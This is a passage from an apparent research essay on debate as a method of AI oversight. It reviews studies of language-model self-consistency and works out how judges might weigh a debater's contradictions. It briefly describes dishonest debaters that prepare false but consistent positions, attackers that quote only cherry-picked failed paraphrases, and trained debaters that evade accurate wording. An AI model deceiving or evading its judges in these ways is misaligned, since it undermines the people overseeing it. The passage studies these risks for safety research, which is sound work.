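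Conrad and Schober had seen a larger effect in a 1997 laboratory experiment, in which people answered questions about fictional characters and the researchers knew the right answers. When a case clearly fitted the question, people were extremely accurate with or without explanations. When it didn't, as when a character babysat for several families and the question was whether she had more than one job, explanations made answers almost 60% more accurate, but interviews with explanations took more than three times as long.

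An attacker who collects quick yes-or-no answers is like the interviewers who couldn't explain anything. The defender will have understood some of the conceded statements differently, so a contradiction built from them would be accidental. The size of the problem depends on the topic, and the official definitions had some unusual exclusions. Conrad and Schober also don't extend their results to questions about opinions, which are more common in debates.

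Waiting for the defender to ask for clarification isn't enough. In a sample of transcribed interviews, people asked for an explanation on only 6 of 165 questions, although the interviewers had encouraged them to ask. Most people who misunderstood a question apparently didn't realise it. This differs from Aristotle's explanation that honest defenders kept quiet about ambiguity to avoid seeming obstructive.

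The interviewers therefore explained most terms without being asked. They gave 143 explanations in the sample, and 108 changed nothing, which is partly why the interviews took longer. An attacker could save time by wording the question to rule out the most common misunderstanding. Conrad and Schober estimate that adding "professional" to the question about moving, and excluding people's own transport costs, might have prevented 130 misunderstandings. This wouldn't have worked for household furniture, where people misunderstood 23 of the definition's 26 parts.

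### Do language models answer consistently?

A language model can contradict itself even when it understands every word. The strongest recent evidence comes from *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), in which Imel and Qi tested three small models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They asked each model for the probability of a claim and, separately, for the probability of its exact opposite. In one set of tests, a token had to be either red or blue, and the model gave a probability for "the token is red" in one conversation and for "the token is blue" in another.

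The models also saw an earlier estimate of their own and the estimates of several other agents. When Imel and Qi reversed the claim, they reversed these numbers too, so that 0.8 became 0.2. The information was therefore the same in both conversations. If $q_0$ is the model's probability for the claim and $q_1$ its probability for the opposite, a consistent model has

$$q_0 + q_1 = 1$$

Across 2,304 simulated situations, Qwen's two probabilities added up to 1.18 on average. All three models failed the test with two possible outcomes. Reversing the claim changed their answers two to ten times as much as paraphrasing it did.

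Suppose a debater with Qwen's average error gave a probability of 0.59 to both "the relief will be durable" and "the relief will not be durable". An attacker who asked both questions would get two contradictory concessions. The debater couldn't excuse them by saying they were hedged, because under Edgington's rule the doubts about two contradictory statements must sum to at least 1, and here they sum to only 0.82.

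A debater could correct this by asking itself both questions and averaging its answer to one with what its answer to the other implies:

$$q = \frac{q_0 + (1 - q_1)}{2}$$

With 0.59 for both, this repair gives 0.5. Imel and Qi tested it over several rounds in which the models' answers became part of their later questions. The repaired answers were consistent, but by the last round they were more accurate than answers to the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models. Imel and Qi point out that a model that always answers 0.5 passes the consistency test perfectly, so passing it doesn't show that a model is accurate. A dishonest debater could likewise prepare a false position that never contradicts itself.

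Larger models look much steadier on paraphrases, though the evidence is thin. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) ten moral dilemmas in two wordings each. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings of nine or ten dilemmas, whether or not it reasoned at length before answering. Across all models and settings, the verdicts matched in 94 of 100 comparisons. But all 100 comparisons use the same ten dilemmas, which Madur wrote himself, and the margin of error for each model is about ±20 percentage points.

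Some of the mismatches may have nothing to do with wording. Madur asked every question three times, and the verdict varied between identical requests on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios in the full study, depending on the model and setting. An attacker who wants to show that a rewording changed a debater's answer should therefore also repeat the original question.

Models seem fairly good at recognising one kind of conflict however it is worded. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tests sentences of the form "p, but I don't believe that p", which sound absurd although both halves could be true. Nearly all the models tested ranked such sentences as people do. The researchers then reworded the second half or put other material between the halves, as when a speaker says that two gates are closed, then denies believing that the first one is. Models from every family accepted the new versions no more often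 than the originals. This is encouraging for model judges, but it concerns overall rates of acceptance, so a model could still change its verdict on individual sentences.

Results for some older models are much worse. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared the probabilities models gave to possible answers about cause and effect before and after a paraphrase. For all but one model, the average correlation was below 0.2, where 1 would mean the probabilities rose and fell together perfectly.

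These studies can't show whether newer models are steadier, because they used different tasks and measures, and the models differ in size as well as age. Imel and Qi's paper is one of the most recent, yet the small models it tested failed badly, and Madur didn't test reversed claims. A fair comparison would put the same pairs of questions to several generations of models of similar size.

### How many contradictions should an honest debater produce?

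Even a low rate of inconsistency matters when the attacker can ask many questions. Suppose an honest debater contradicts itself on 3% of paraphrase pairs, and that each pair is independent of the others. The chance of at least one contradiction in 20 pairs is

$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$$

A judge who voted against every debater caught in a contradiction would then reject an honest debater almost half the time. To keep that risk below 5%, the debater would have to contradict itself on at most about one pair in 390.

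A contradiction would still be some evidence of dishonesty if dishonest debaters contradicted themselves more often. Suppose they do so on 10% of pairs. The judge could then require more than one contradiction before voting against a debater:

| The judge votes against a debater with | Honest debaters rejected | Dishonest debaters rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| at least 1 contradiction in 20 pairs | 46% | 88% |
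| at least 3 contradictions in 20 pairs | 2% | 32% |

The stricter requirement protects honest debaters but misses most dishonest ones. Under the looser one, a judge who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the debater is dishonest should raise that to only about two-thirds after seeing at least one contradiction.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A debater that is confused about "durable" may fail on every pair that contains the word. With the same 3% error rate, the chance of at least one contradiction in 20 pairs could range from 3%, if the errors always occur together, to 60%, if no two ever occur in the same debate. Clustered errors would also weaken the rule requiring three contradictions, because one confusion could produce all three. The judge should count contradictions about separate matters and give the debater a chance to explain each.

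The attacker can make this problem worse by choosing which results to show the judge. If it can cross-examine copies of the defender outside the main debate, it might try 100 pairs of wordings and quote only the one that failed. With a 3% error rate per pair, an honest defender would fail at least once in 95% of such searches. The judge therefore needs to know how many pairs the attacker tried. The attacker should also put the failed pair to several more copies, since a random slip will usually disappear and a real conflict in the defender's position should recur. Before any of this, the judge has to decide whether the two wordings are equivalent, using whatever rule the debate has for paraphrases.

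None of these experiments trained a debater to win in front of a judge and then measured how often it refused the attacker's wording. So they can't show whether training makes such refusals more common, or whether judges can tell justified refusals from evasions. An experiment could test the judges in simple worlds like Imel and Qi's, where the experimenters know what is true, by making the attacker's wording accurate in some debates and subtly false in others. The experimenters could then check whether judges penalise defenders less for refusing false wording, which is an honest objection, than for refusing accurate wording, which is an evasion.
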